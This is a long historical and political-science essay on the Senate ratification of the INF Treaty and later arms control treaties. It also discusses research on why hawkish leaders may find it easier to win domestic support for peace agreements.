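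Pressure from allies explains Reagan's talks on missiles in Europe better than the freeze movement does. Western European governments had agreed to take American missiles on the understanding that Washington would also negotiate, and they faced large protests at home. Reagan opened talks on medium-range missiles in November 1981, before the freeze had reached Congress, so the American movement cannot have been the main reason for the talks.

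Some accounts put the turning point in November 1983, when NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had proposed Team B, later concluded that the Soviet fear of attack had been real, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. The scare may have contributed to Reagan's noticeably more conciliatory speech in January 1984. But the board's finding does not show what motivated Reagan, whose language had begun to change 19 months before the exercise.

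Reagan's own views are harder to separate from politics. In the autumn of 1983 he told George Shultz, his secretary of state, that if "arms control remains an issue" he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner cites this as a response to the protests, and the first part of the remark supports that reading. But Reagan did not need to go so much further than the freeze to satisfy public opinion, and the idea horrified Shultz and other officials. The proposal is easier to explain if Reagan himself disliked nuclear weapons. He had also long argued that the United States should rearm before it bargained, and by 1984 he could tell voters that it had rearmed.

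The events of 1984 make it hard to give the movement most of the credit for Reagan's return to negotiation. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks when the first American missiles reached Europe in late 1983. News coverage of the freeze was falling, and Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, endorsed the freeze and lost 49 states. Reagan nevertheless received Gromyko at the White House in September 1984, and he agreed to new talks in January 1985, when he could not run for president again.

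Wittner argues that the movement also influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that March and met Western peace campaigners often. Gorbachev acknowledged a debt to antiwar groups, but he also wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race. The movement influenced Reagan most in 1982 and 1983, when he needed votes for the MX from members of Congress whose constituents had just voted for a freeze.

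## Ratifying the INF Treaty, 1987–1988

On 27 May 1988, the Senate approved Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) by 93 votes to 5. It was the first arms treaty with Moscow to pass the Senate since the ABM Treaty of 1972. Reagan had campaigned against Ford's arms talks in 1976 and against SALT II in 1980, and some conservatives who had agreed with him in those campaigns now accused him of appeasement.

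### What the treaty did

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Unlike SALT, which had capped forces, it required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including those in storage or with conventional warheads. The ban covered some 2,611 missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*.

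Moscow gave up more than Washington. It had to scrap 650 SS-20s, its main medium-range missile, while the United States scrapped 429 Pershing II and cruise missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*. Each SS-20 carried three warheads and each American missile carried one, so the gap in warheads was even wider. But the treaty affected only about 4 per cent of the two countries' deployed warheads and did not cover their long-range missiles.

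The inspection rules went far beyond SALT, which had relied on satellites and listening posts. American inspectors would be based at the factory in Votkinsk, near the Urals, that assembled the SS-20, and Soviet inspectors at a Pershing plant in Utah. Each side could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year during the treaty's early years. Votkinsk also made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed but that looked very much like the SS-20. The Soviets therefore agreed to open SS-25 shelters so that American satellites could photograph what was inside.

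A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling because a single missile in the open proves a violation, but missiles can still be hidden. Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican and the treaty's chief opponent in the Senate, pointed out that American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many SS-20s existed, and argued that Moscow could have hidden hundreds. Paul Nitze, who had led the opposition to SALT II, defended Reagan's treaty. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a report of his testimony, he conceded that no inspection system could rule out hidden missiles, but argued that the Soviets would trust them less each year because they could not flight-test them.

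### From the zero option to a treaty

In October 1981 Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defence, urged him to propose that both sides give up all their medium-range missiles. The Pentagon had borrowed this "zero option" from the Europeans. The new American missiles had not yet reached Europe, so the Soviet Union would be giving up existing missiles in return for a promise not to deploy planned ones. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, thought the proposal could never be a basis for negotiation and wanted to ask for "the lowest possible number". According to the historian Granieri's *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, when Haig conceded that zero was the ultimate goal, Weinberger replied, "then we should say so". Reagan agreed with Weinberger and announced the offer on 18 November.

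Many arms control experts thought the zero option was a clever way to avoid an agreement. Granieri argues that Reagan proposed it sincerely, because he detested nuclear weapons in a way most of his conservative supporters did not. The Pentagon's motives were more mixed. Weinberger wanted a bold plan "to capture world opinion", and a 1983 Defense Department paper warned that European opponents of the new missiles would lose interest in the talks if Washington abandoned the zero option.

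The Soviets refused the offer and walked out of the talks when American missiles arrived in late 1983. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev was willing to remove medium-range missiles from Europe, with each side keeping 100 warheads elsewhere. But he would do so only as part of a package that restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile shield, and Reagan refused.

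Gorbachev dropped this condition in February 1987. He later agreed to eliminate the SS-23, a shorter-range missile that the Soviet Union had just deployed, according to the National Security Archive (2019). He also gave up the 100 warheads he had wanted to keep in Asia. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, removed another obstacle in August when he decided to retire 72 old Pershing IA missiles that carried American warheads (Time).

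Separating the missiles from SDI probably helped Reagan as much in the Senate as in the negotiations. Conservatives prized SDI, and he would have lost many more Republican votes if the treaty had restricted it.

Gorbachev and Reagan both had reasons to settle in 1987. Gorbachev hoped to follow the treaty with a 50 per cent cut in long-range weapons before Reagan left office. *Elusive Equality* (Vigil, 2014) argues that Gorbachev gave up the Soviet pursuit of nuclear equality to get an agreement. Reagan was trying to recover from the Iran-Contra scandal, in which his staff had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. In December 1986 he wrote in his diary that 60 per cent of Americans did not think he was telling the truth.

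### The doubts of Nixon and Kissinger

The most serious criticism came from the two men who had designed détente. In April 1987 Nixon and Kissinger published their first joint statement since leaving office, warning Reagan against "the wrong kind of deal". Their main concern was that NATO relied on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union's much larger conventional forces in Europe. Without medium-range missiles there, an American president might have to answer a Soviet invasion with missiles launched from the United States, which would put American cities at risk. Both Soviet leaders and Europeans might doubt that he would do it.

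Nixon and Kissinger wanted to tie the final withdrawal of American missiles to an agreement ending Soviet conventional superiority, and they wanted Moscow to give up its missiles in Asia. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, called the conventional condition "a killer amendment" in the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Spurns Nixon, Kissinger View*. He said the imbalance had existed before the American missiles arrived and would be no worse after they left. The two sides had also been discussing conventional cuts for more than a decade with almost no result. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's former aide, agreed with Adelman that nobody could negotiate both agreements at once.

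Gorbachev met the critics' demand on Asia before he signed the treaty. Their point about conventional forces was harder to answer, since Adelman claimed only that the treaty would restore the situation of 1983. Some NATO governments shared the critics' worry, but the European public strongly favoured eliminating the missiles. *Milestones*, by State Department historians, calls that public opinion decisive.

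After the signing, Kissinger said he would not have made the agreement but would support ratifying it, because "we cannot keep making agreements that we don't ratify" (Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger Sees Shortcomings in Treaty*). Jeane Kirkpatrick similarly told the Senate that the treaty left Europe somewhat more vulnerable, but that rejecting it would make Europeans fear that the United States had become ungovernable (Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Defense Chief Brown Supports INF Treaty*). The fate of SALT II may therefore have helped Reagan, because even sceptics did not want the Senate to leave another signed treaty unratified.

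### The Anti-Appeasement Alliance

Conservative activists were angrier. In May 1987 *National Review*, the magazine that had done much to promote Reagan's career, ran the cover line "Reagan's Suicide Pact". On 4 December, four days before the signing, Howard Phillips and Richard Viguerie announced an "Anti-Appeasement Alliance" with about 25 charter members. Phillips ran the Conservative Caucus, a lobbying group, and Viguerie raised money for conservative causes by mail. Phillips called Reagan "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda", and Viguerie said Reagan had joined "the liberals, the Democrats and the Soviets" (Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty*). The Caucus later paid for an advertisement likening Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed the Munich agreement with Hitler. The advertisement claimed the treaty would help Moscow dominate Western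 Europe, according to Unredacted's *The Conservative Caucus in 1988* (2010).

Reagan had provoked some of this. The day before the alliance's press conference, he told television interviewers that some opponents of the treaty had accepted, deep down, "that war is inevitable". Malcolm Wallop, the Wyoming Republican who had defended Team B, called the remark offensive on the Senate floor.

The revolt was smaller than its language suggested. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Sparks Disagreement* pointed out that Viguerie had backed two of Reagan's rivals for the 1980 nomination and that Phillips was a longstanding critic of the president. Other hawks stayed with Reagan. Weinberger, who had left the Pentagon in November, endorsed the treaty and found it "ironic" that the press thought he opposed something he had first proposed. Ben Wattenberg, who had helped organise Jackson's wing of the Democrats,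 argued in the Los Angeles Times' *America's Conservatives Mustn't Block the Fruits of Peace Through Strength* that conservatives were refusing the reward for their own policy. He warned that Democrats would take the credit.

### The Republican candidates of 1988

Of the six Republicans running to succeed Reagan, only Vice President George Bush fully supported the treaty. Time's *An Offer They Can Refuse* set out the others' positions as the signing approached:

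- Jack Kemp, a congressman from New York, wanted Moscow to comply with earlier agreements before it got a new one.
- Pat Robertson, a television evangelist, asked for a "rollback" of the Soviet empire.
- Pete du Pont, a former governor of Delaware, worried mainly that Moscow would try to block SDI.
- Haig thought the treaty would increase the Soviet advantage in conventional forces and weaken NATO.
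- Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, said he had not yet read the treaty.

Most Republican voters supported the treaty, while most of their party's presidential candidates opposed it. A CBS/*New York Times* poll found that 63 per cent of Republicans liked the treaty, almost the same share as among all adults. Support was 77 per cent among likely Republican voters in Iowa, which would vote early. According to *Time*, Kemp, du Pont and Robertson opposed the treaty because they were far behind and needed the support of the most conservative activists to stay in the race. All six Democratic candidates gladly declared their support for the treaty.

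Dole endorsed the treaty on 17 December, after meeting Reagan at the White House. A commentary that month in the Los Angeles Times' *GOP* estimated that Dole and Bush together had the backing of 65 to 75 per cent of Republican voters, against 20 per cent for the four candidates who opposed the treaty. In 1976 Reagan had nearly taken the nomination from Ford with a similar attack on agreements with Moscow. None of the four had Reagan's following, and they had to persuade Republicans that Reagan himself had gone soft on Moscow.

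### The amendments

Helms, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, objected at its hearings that the treaty destroyed missiles but let each side keep the warheads, which Moscow might then aim at the United States in other missiles. Administration officials answered that Washington had insisted on keeping the warheads, partly to avoid a shortage of nuclear material and partly to keep Soviet inspectors away from American warhead designs, according to Time's *INF Faces a Final Hurdle*. The committee approved the treaty by 17 votes to 2, with only Helms and Larry Pressler of South Dakota opposed.

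Opponents had little hope of getting the 34 votes needed to block the treaty, but a simple majority could change its text, and any change would have forced Reagan to renegotiate with Moscow. Most of their proposals therefore dealt with Soviet behaviour that few senators would want to defend. The Senate disposed of these proposals quickly, usually by voting to table them, or set them aside. The figures here come from Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 565* and the roll calls that followed it.

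| Date in May 1988 | Sponsor | Proposal | Vote against the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Helms | Declare the treaty invalid because Gorbachev was a party official, not a government one | 91–6 |
| 20 | Symms | Wait until the president certified that Moscow was obeying the 1963 test ban | 87–10 |
| 20 | Symms | Wait for the same certificate on biological and chemical weapons | 86–11 |
| 20 | Symms | Wait for the same certificate on SALT II | 89–8 |
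| 23 | Helms | Wait until the president certified the Soviet figures for SS-20s | 81–13 |
| 23 | Wallop | Ban any missile stage that looked like, or could replace, one from a banned missile | 68–26 |
| 23 | Humphrey | Wait until both countries ratified a treaty cutting long-range weapons | 81–5 |
| 25 | Helms | Let either side withdraw if the other gave false information | 89–9 |

Steve Symms of Idaho was asking for Soviet compliance with SALT II, a treaty that conservatives had helped to block and that the United States had stopped observing in 1986. Wallop's amendment came closest to passing, though it fell far short of a majority. It probably did better than the others because it addressed a real problem, the resemblance between the SS-20 and the permitted SS-25.

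On 25 May Helms admitted, "I am licked" (Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*). That night the Senate voted 69 to 28 against an attempt by Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, to exempt cruise missiles with conventional warheads. He argued that NATO needed them to offset the larger Soviet-led armies. The administration had agreed to ban them partly because an exemption would have been hard to verify.

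Senators found real faults in the treaty. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees raised questions that Shultz had to return to Geneva to settle with Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, which delayed the final debate by several days. The Senate got clarifications from Moscow without changing the treaty's text.

### The fight over what the treaty meant

The hardest argument of the debate was between Reagan and senators who supported the INF Treaty. Reagan wanted to test parts of SDI, but the ABM Treaty restricted missile defences, so his administration adopted a "broad" interpretation that would allow the tests. Democrats held to the "narrow" interpretation, which they said the Senate had approved in 1972. Both sides cited the secret record of the original negotiations.

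The Senate's consent would mean little if a president could reinterpret a treaty using records that senators had never seen. A contributor to The New York Review of Books wrote that if the president and the Senate understood a treaty differently when they approved it, they might not have jointly agreed to anything that bound the United States.

Democrats responded by demanding the entire INF negotiating record, which filled 31 volumes. A diplomat writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) doubted that any senator read it. The Foreign Relations Committee also attached a condition, named after Joseph Biden of Delaware, that let the Senate hold future presidents to what officials had told senators about the treaty.

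Robert Byrd, the majority leader, replaced this with a compromise that omitted the committee's reference to the Constitution. It required the president to interpret the treaty according to "the common understanding" that he and the Senate shared when the Senate gave its consent. The condition was part of the Senate's resolution, so Moscow did not have to agree to it. The Senate adopted the condition on 26 May by 72 votes to 27, with 20 Republicans in favour, including Dole. Hollings was the only Democrat to vote against it.

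Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, objected that presidents would now have to negotiate one treaty with a foreign government and another with the Senate. Pete Wilson, a California Republican, then proposed that no interpretation should bind the United States unless it bound the Soviet Union equally. Byrd thought this would cancel his own condition and threatened to let Reagan go to the Moscow summit without a treaty. The Senate set Wilson's proposal aside by 53 votes to 45. No amendment to the treaty's text had come nearly as close to passing.

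Reagan accepted the Senate's consent but rejected its condition. In a letter of 10 June, published by the Reagan Library (1988), he argued that the Senate could not change the president's constitutional powers by attaching conditions to a treaty. He warned that a treaty might mean one thing in international law and another in American law. He also promised to keep to the interpretation his officials had given the Senate, so he did not expect the disagreement to matter in practice.

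In 1988 the Democrats asked for more control over how presidents interpreted treaties, whereas Nunn had asked for defence spending in 1979. Their demand would not weaken the treaty, and they had leverage because Reagan wanted to exchange the ratification documents with Gorbachev at the summit.

### Five votes against

The five senators who voted no on 27 May were Helms, Symms, Wallop, Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire and Hollings, the only Democrat. Biden and John Glenn did not vote. Even optimistic supporters had expected about ten votes against.

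### Why it passed

The most obvious explanation is that the treaty's terms were good for the United States. The Soviet Union gave up more missiles and far more warheads, and Reagan kept SDI. SALT II had no comparable concession. Senators who doubted SALT II could point to Soviet advantages in its text, such as the heavy missiles it allowed, but in 1988 critics had to argue that eliminating the same classes of missiles on both sides would harm NATO indirectly.

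Reagan's toughness may have helped produce those terms. He kept zero as his goal for six years and put American missiles in Europe, which gave him something to trade. But NATO had agreed to deploy those missiles in 1979, under Carter, and Moscow did not accept zero until Gorbachev was in power. Since the missiles and Gorbachev both arrived before the breakthrough, it is hard to say how much each contributed. The Soviets returned to the talks in 1985 but made their largest concessions only in 1987, which suggests that Gorbachev's aims mattered at least as much as the missiles.

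The INF Treaty also allowed on-site inspection, including at a Soviet missile factory, whereas Carter had to defend a SALT II treaty that relied on monitoring from a distance. Inspections did not satisfy Helms, but they left moderate senators with much less to worry about.

Reagan's reputation as a hawk made it easier to win Republican support for the treaty. A hawk is less likely to be suspected of being willing to sign anything, and Bush used this argument when he said that Reagan "would never sign a dumb treaty" (Los Angeles Times (1987)). Howard Baker, who had opposed SALT II as Republican leader in 1979, was Reagan's chief of staff in 1988 and stayed in Washington to help get the INF Treaty ratified. Goldfien, in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, considers Reagan's hawkish reputation crucial to winning support at home, but thinks that Gorbachev's dovishness contributed as much or more to ending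 the Cold War.

Reagan's reputation clearly increased the margin, though a Democratic president might still have won approval for the same treaty. The 52 Democrats and 20 Republicans who passed Byrd's condition would have been enough. But those Republicans were voting on a Republican president's treaty with their own leader's support, and some would probably have asked a Democrat for something in return for their votes.

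The Democratic majority in the Senate helped Reagan because most Democrats already wanted arms control. It also set the timetable, overriding conservatives who were willing to let the debate run past the summit. But Democrats held even more Senate seats in 1979, and Carter still fell short on SALT II because he could not win over enough Republicans and hawkish Democrats. Reagan succeeded where Carter had not because the leaders of both parties supported him.

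Public approval probably mattered less. About 62 per cent of Americans approved of the INF Treaty in late 1987, but Carter's SALT II treaty had been at least as popular in the spring of 1979, and its support collapsed after well-known critics attacked it. In 1988, by contrast, most of the INF Treaty's leading critics, including Kissinger and Kirkpatrick, told the Senate or the public that they preferred ratifying it to rejecting it.

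Reagan was also lucky in his timing. SALT II had run into one foreign crisis after another in late 1979, but no such crisis interrupted the Senate's work on the INF Treaty in May 1988. Soviet troops had begun leaving Afghanistan two days before the floor debate opened. Even if a new crisis had come, it would have had to turn 28 of the treaty's 93 supporters against it to defeat it.

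## Treaty votes after the Cold War and research on hawks and doves, 1991–2026

The Senate voted on several major arms treaties after the INF Treaty, and Republican support for them fell sharply. START I cut American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and START II would have cut them further but never took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned chemical weapons worldwide, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have ended nuclear test explosions. New START replaced START I after the earlier treaty expired.

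Most of the figures below come from *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018), an article on the concessions presidents make to get arms treaties approved. It dates the START I vote to 1994, when the treaty took effect, but the Senate voted in October 1992.

| Treaty | Signed by | Senate vote | For–against | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | George H. W. Bush, 1991 | 1992 | 93–6 | 88% |
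| START II | Bush, 1993 | 1996 | 87–4 | 91% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Bush, 1993 | 1997 | 74–26 | 53% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Bill Clinton, 1996 | 1999 | 48–51 | 7% |
| New START | Barack Obama, 2010 | 2010 | 71–26 | about a third |

The party of the president who signed each treaty explains only some of this. Republicans supported Bush's START II even though the vote came under Clinton, but nearly half of them opposed the chemical weapons treaty, which Bush had also signed. Jesse Helms, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, delayed that treaty until Clinton agreed to fold the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department, as Helms had long wanted. Bob Dole, who had spoken against the treaty as the Republican presidential candidate in 1996, endorsed it shortly before the vote. The Senate approved it with seven votes to spare.

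### How the test ban failed

Clinton signed the test ban in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Helms refused to hold hearings until Clinton submitted two other agreements that Helms hoped to defeat, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and an agreement on missile defences. Democrats spent two years demanding a vote. They expected Republicans to find the treaty awkward to oppose because the Joint Chiefs of Staff and most of the public supported it.

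Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, was quietly lining up senators against the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. On 30 September 1999 Trent Lott, the majority leader, suddenly offered the Democrats a vote within two weeks. They accepted, then discovered that Kyl already had more than the 34 votes he needed to block it.

That left only a few days for hearings on a treaty that raised difficult technical questions. Opponents argued that other countries could hide very small tests, and that the United States might one day have to explode an ageing warhead to check that the rest still worked. The administration answered that the United States had not tested since 1992, and that a worldwide monitoring network would make cheating riskier. It was spending about $4.5 billion a year so that the weapons laboratories could check warheads without exploding them. But the laboratories' directors told senators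 they could not guarantee this would work, because much of the equipment was years from completion.

Six former secretaries of defence, including Laird, Schlesinger, Rumsfeld and Weinberger, opposed the treaty. Richard Lugar of Indiana also opposed it. Clinton needed him more than any other Republican, because Lugar usually supported arms control and other moderates respected his judgement.

By the second week of October both sides could see that the treaty would fail. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, and Clinton asked Lott for the same thing. But changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a few conservatives wanted to defeat the treaty rather than shelve it. On 13 October it failed to win even a majority, with only four Republicans voting for it.

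A delay would have spared Clinton a public defeat, but it probably would not have won him the 18 or so extra votes he needed. He had the military's support and had already committed money to the laboratories, but he lacked a leading Republican on defence who would tell colleagues that the treaty was safe.

### What Obama promised for New START

In 2002 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), which limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads. It had no inspection rules of its own and relied on those of START I. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the treaty flimsy and tried to strengthen its verification, but the Senate rejected his proposal 50 to 45 and then approved the treaty 95 to 0.

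New START looked much like SORT. It lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads but counted each bomber as carrying only one warhead, so by some measures SORT had made the deeper cut. Obama's officials therefore expected an easy vote, according to Kreps and colleagues. They needed votes from at least nine Republicans.

Republicans objected that the treaty ignored short-range nuclear weapons, in which Russia had a ten-to-one advantage, and that it might restrict American missile defences. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008. But many of the complaints were about Obama himself. Jeff Sessions of Alabama argued that a president who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons would not bargain effectively over them. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in Obama's White House, later said that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, but they doubted that Obama had got the best deal available.

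The administration focused on winning over Kyl, now the second-ranking Senate Republican. His colleagues had more or less left the bargaining to him, and officials had at least 30 exchanges with him between August 2009 and November 2010. Kyl wanted the government to modernise its nuclear arsenal. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion for this over ten years. After Republicans gained seats in the November elections, Obama added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion. In December he assured the Senate in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defence and that he was proceeding with a missile defence system in Europe.

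Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama left the offer in place and turned to Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican, who endorsed the treaty. So did secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents. Obama also had to hurry, because he would need 14 Republican votes instead of nine once the newly elected Senate took office. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December with 26 votes against, more than for any earlier arms treaty with Moscow that the United States ratified.

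It is hard to say how much of the $85 billion was a real concession. Obama agreed that the arsenal needed modernising, though he said the sum was more than he would have chosen. He had also offered most of it before the final stage of bargaining with Kyl. Still, Clinton's money for the laboratories in 1999 had gained him very little, while Obama's came with months of negotiation, after which a Republican was willing to vouch for the treaty.

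New START took effect in February 2011 for ten years. Its text allowed one extension of up to five years, which Joe Biden and Putin used in 2021 without another Senate vote. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for another year if Washington did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement, but the modernisation programme that had helped win Senate approval for it continued.

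### Why voters might trust a hawk's peace offer

Nixon's trip to China in 1972 produced the saying that only Nixon could go to China. Researchers call the general claim the hawk's advantage: leaders known as hawks meet less resistance at home when they make peace with an adversary. The economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi gave it a formal basis in 1998, in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*

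They start from the fact that a president knows more than voters do about whether an agreement would be safe. Voters cannot read the intelligence reports, but they can see what the president proposes and have some idea of his leanings. A dove might propose an agreement because conditions are good or simply because he likes agreements. A hawk dislikes them, so when he proposes one, voters can more safely conclude that conditions are good.

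An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that conditions favour a deal half the time. A dove always proposes one when conditions are good, and does so 60 per cent of the time when they are bad. A hawk proposes one 40 per cent of the time when conditions are good and 5 per cent of the time when they are bad. After each proposal, voters should estimate the chance that conditions are good as follows:

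- Dove: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 63 per cent
- Hawk: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.025), or about 89 per cent

If voters need to be 75 per cent sure before they support a deal, only the hawk can persuade them, but the hawk proposes a deal just 22.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the dove. If voters need to be only 60 per cent sure, they will accept either leader's proposal, and the dove will make peace much more often. The hawk's advantage in persuading voters therefore does not imply that hawks make most peace agreements.

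In *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005), the political scientist Kenneth Schultz considered two rivals who distrust each other, where the first to cooperate risks exploitation by the other and punishment from voters at home. A dove looks naive if the offer goes wrong, while a committed hawk could survive the failure more easily but does not want to cooperate. The leader most likely to cooperate first is a moderate with a hawkish reputation, who wants an agreement enough to take the risk and gains politically because the attempt makes him seem closer to the centre.

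Reagan fits this description fairly well, given his hard-line reputation and his dislike of nuclear weapons. But a leader's real views are hard to know beforehand, and almost any hawk who makes peace will look like a moderate afterwards.

### The price a dove pays

Schultz later worked with Sarah Kreps and Elizabeth Saunders on a model in which doves can also succeed. Alongside the president and the foreign rival, it adds two kinds of senator. One casts the deciding vote but does not know whether the rival will keep its promises. The other is a defence specialist who knows as much as the president and can endorse the treaty or refuse to.

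Each American politician in the model weighs the cost of military spending against what military strength can win:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources the United States spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and g measures how much the politician values international gains relative to consumption at home. A hawk has a higher g than a dove. The politician's preferred m is √(g × f) − f.

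If the United States and its rival each spend 20 per cent, a politician with a g of 0.8 wants to stay at 20 per cent. One with a g of 0.45 would prefer 10 per cent, even if the rival cuts nothing. A president with the second set of preferences might sign a treaty while expecting the rival to cheat, because the treaty would help him justify cuts he already wanted. The deciding senator knows this and so has reason to hesitate. Sessions raised roughly this concern about Obama.

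The Senate can infer from a moderate hawk's signature that the treaty is safe, because he would cut arms only if the rival were going to comply. The most hawkish president signs nothing, because he will not make even the smallest cut the rival would accept.

A dovish president can reassure the Senate by winning over the specialist, who is usually more hawkish than other senators and can ask for something in return. Other senators can learn something from how much the president concedes, because the specialist would demand more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one. The concession is normally military spending that the treaty does not cover. An unrelated favour, such as a road in the specialist's state, would not support the claim that the whole package was safe.

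Doves can get treaties approved, but they have to concede more than hawks do, a difference Kreps and colleagues call the ratification premium. A dove's treaty may therefore reduce military effort by less than one would expect from its headline numbers.

Their cases are SALT I, SALT II, SORT and New START. Nixon promised new weapons in 1972, but Kissinger later wrote that the administration was determined to build them anyway, so Nixon conceded little by promising them. Carter resented having to raise defence spending in 1979. They think he nearly won Sam Nunn's endorsement in return before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and they cite Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved SALT II in the second half of August 1979. This looks optimistic given the polls and the many undecided senators that autumn. Nunn also does not fit the model perfectly, because his voting record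 put him slightly to the left of the senator whose vote Carter needed.

SORT and New START make a better comparison because their terms were so similar. But Bush would have had an easier vote than Obama even if his reputation as a hawk had influenced nobody, because the opposition party he faced generally liked arms control and preferred a weak treaty to none, while the one Obama faced generally disliked arms control and wanted to deny him a victory.

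The model cannot separate these explanations because it treats a senator who wants the president to fail the same as a more hawkish senator who does not care who gets the credit. In both cases, the president must offer more to win ratification. Kreps and colleagues therefore expect Democratic presidents to have to offer more for treaties as partisanship grows, which will give them more reason to use executive agreements instead.

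Another weakness is that the foreign rival in the model does not react to the side payment. A real rival might refuse to reduce its missiles if the American president had to promise new weapons to win approval. Moscow does not seem to have objected to what Carter and Obama promised, perhaps because it expected both sides to keep improving the weapons that the treaties did not limit.

### Experiments on the public

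History is a poor test of the hawk's advantage because leaders choose when to seek peace. If doves know they face more suspicion, they may wait for unusually good conditions, which would make their record look better than it otherwise would. Goldfien cites some evidence of this from James Kim, whose work suggests that dovish leaders pursue diplomacy with rivals when they are comfortably ahead in the polls.

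Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving people the same story and changing only the leader's reputation. Mattes and Weeks (2019) ran a series of them for *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* and found that hawks had a domestic advantage over doves in starting a reconciliation with an enemy. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, as Cukierman and Tommasi would expect. They also saw a hawk who sought peace as more moderate, as Schultz would expect. The advantage held whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

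Peace also depends on how the other country responds. In April and May 2021, two further experiments tested how 4,575 American adults would respond to a Russian offer. In the scenario, set in 2027, the United States and Russia were competing in the Arctic, and a fictional Russian president, described as either a hawk or a dove, announced that he was closing military bases there. Respondents then said whether the American president should close some American bases too. In one experiment the United States had nine bases and Russia had seven, and the other reversed the numbers.

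| Stronger side in the Arctic | Bases Russia closes | Average support for closing American bases | Extra support if the Russian leader is a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | under 3 points, not statistically significant |
| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

When the Russian leader closed a single base, respondents in both experiments were 31 percentage points more likely to believe that he wanted peace if he was a dove than if he was a hawk. This made them more willing to close American bases in return, except when Russia would still have been stronger afterwards. In that case, few wanted to close bases under either kind of leader. Closing most of the bases instead of one did not significantly narrow the gap between hawks and doves.

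A hawk may therefore find it easier to win support for a peace offer at home but harder to convince people abroad that it is sincere. The experiments tested only Americans, so they do not show how people in Russia or China would react to an American hawk.

### Goldfien on Reagan and Gorbachev

The Cold War ended with a hawk leading the United States and a dove, Gorbachev, leading the Soviet Union. Goldfien argues that Gorbachev did not hinder peace, even if hawks are generally better at making it, because he did not have to face voters.

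In this account, hawks have credibility with the public and doves have the motivation to seek agreements. An elected leader has to persuade the public, so credibility matters more, while an autocrat can act on his own preferences, so motivation matters more. The best pairing for ending a rivalry is therefore an elected hawk and an autocratic dove.

By the same reasoning, a foreign government prefers to negotiate with an elected hawk because he can carry out the agreements he signs. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he "preferred rightists" for this reason. Whether an autocrat can carry out an agreement is less of a worry, so it makes sense to prefer one who wants to cooperate.

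Autocrats may still have to satisfy senior officials, as when the Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Goldfien argues that such officials usually know as much about foreign affairs as the leader does, so they do not need to guess from his reputation whether an agreement is safe. Being a hawk therefore gives him no special advantage with them.

The Reagan case supports several parts of this. Reagan's approval on Soviet policy rose as he engaged with Moscow, whereas Carter's had fallen as he sought cooperation. In July 1986 Nixon visited Gorbachev and encouraged him to deal with Reagan rather than wait for a more dovish successor. After Reagan died in 2004, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality had been the trust of the American people.

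Gorbachev replaced the long-serving Gromyko as foreign minister with Shevardnadze and surrounded himself with officials who favoured cooperation. An elected dove might have felt obliged to appoint some hawks. Gorbachev's manner also helped Reagan at home. By the time Gorbachev came to Washington to sign the INF Treaty, twice as many Americans viewed him favourably as unfavourably, and 60 per cent thought he was different from earlier Soviet leaders. Goldfien found no sign that Reagan worried that Soviet public opinion might block an agreement.

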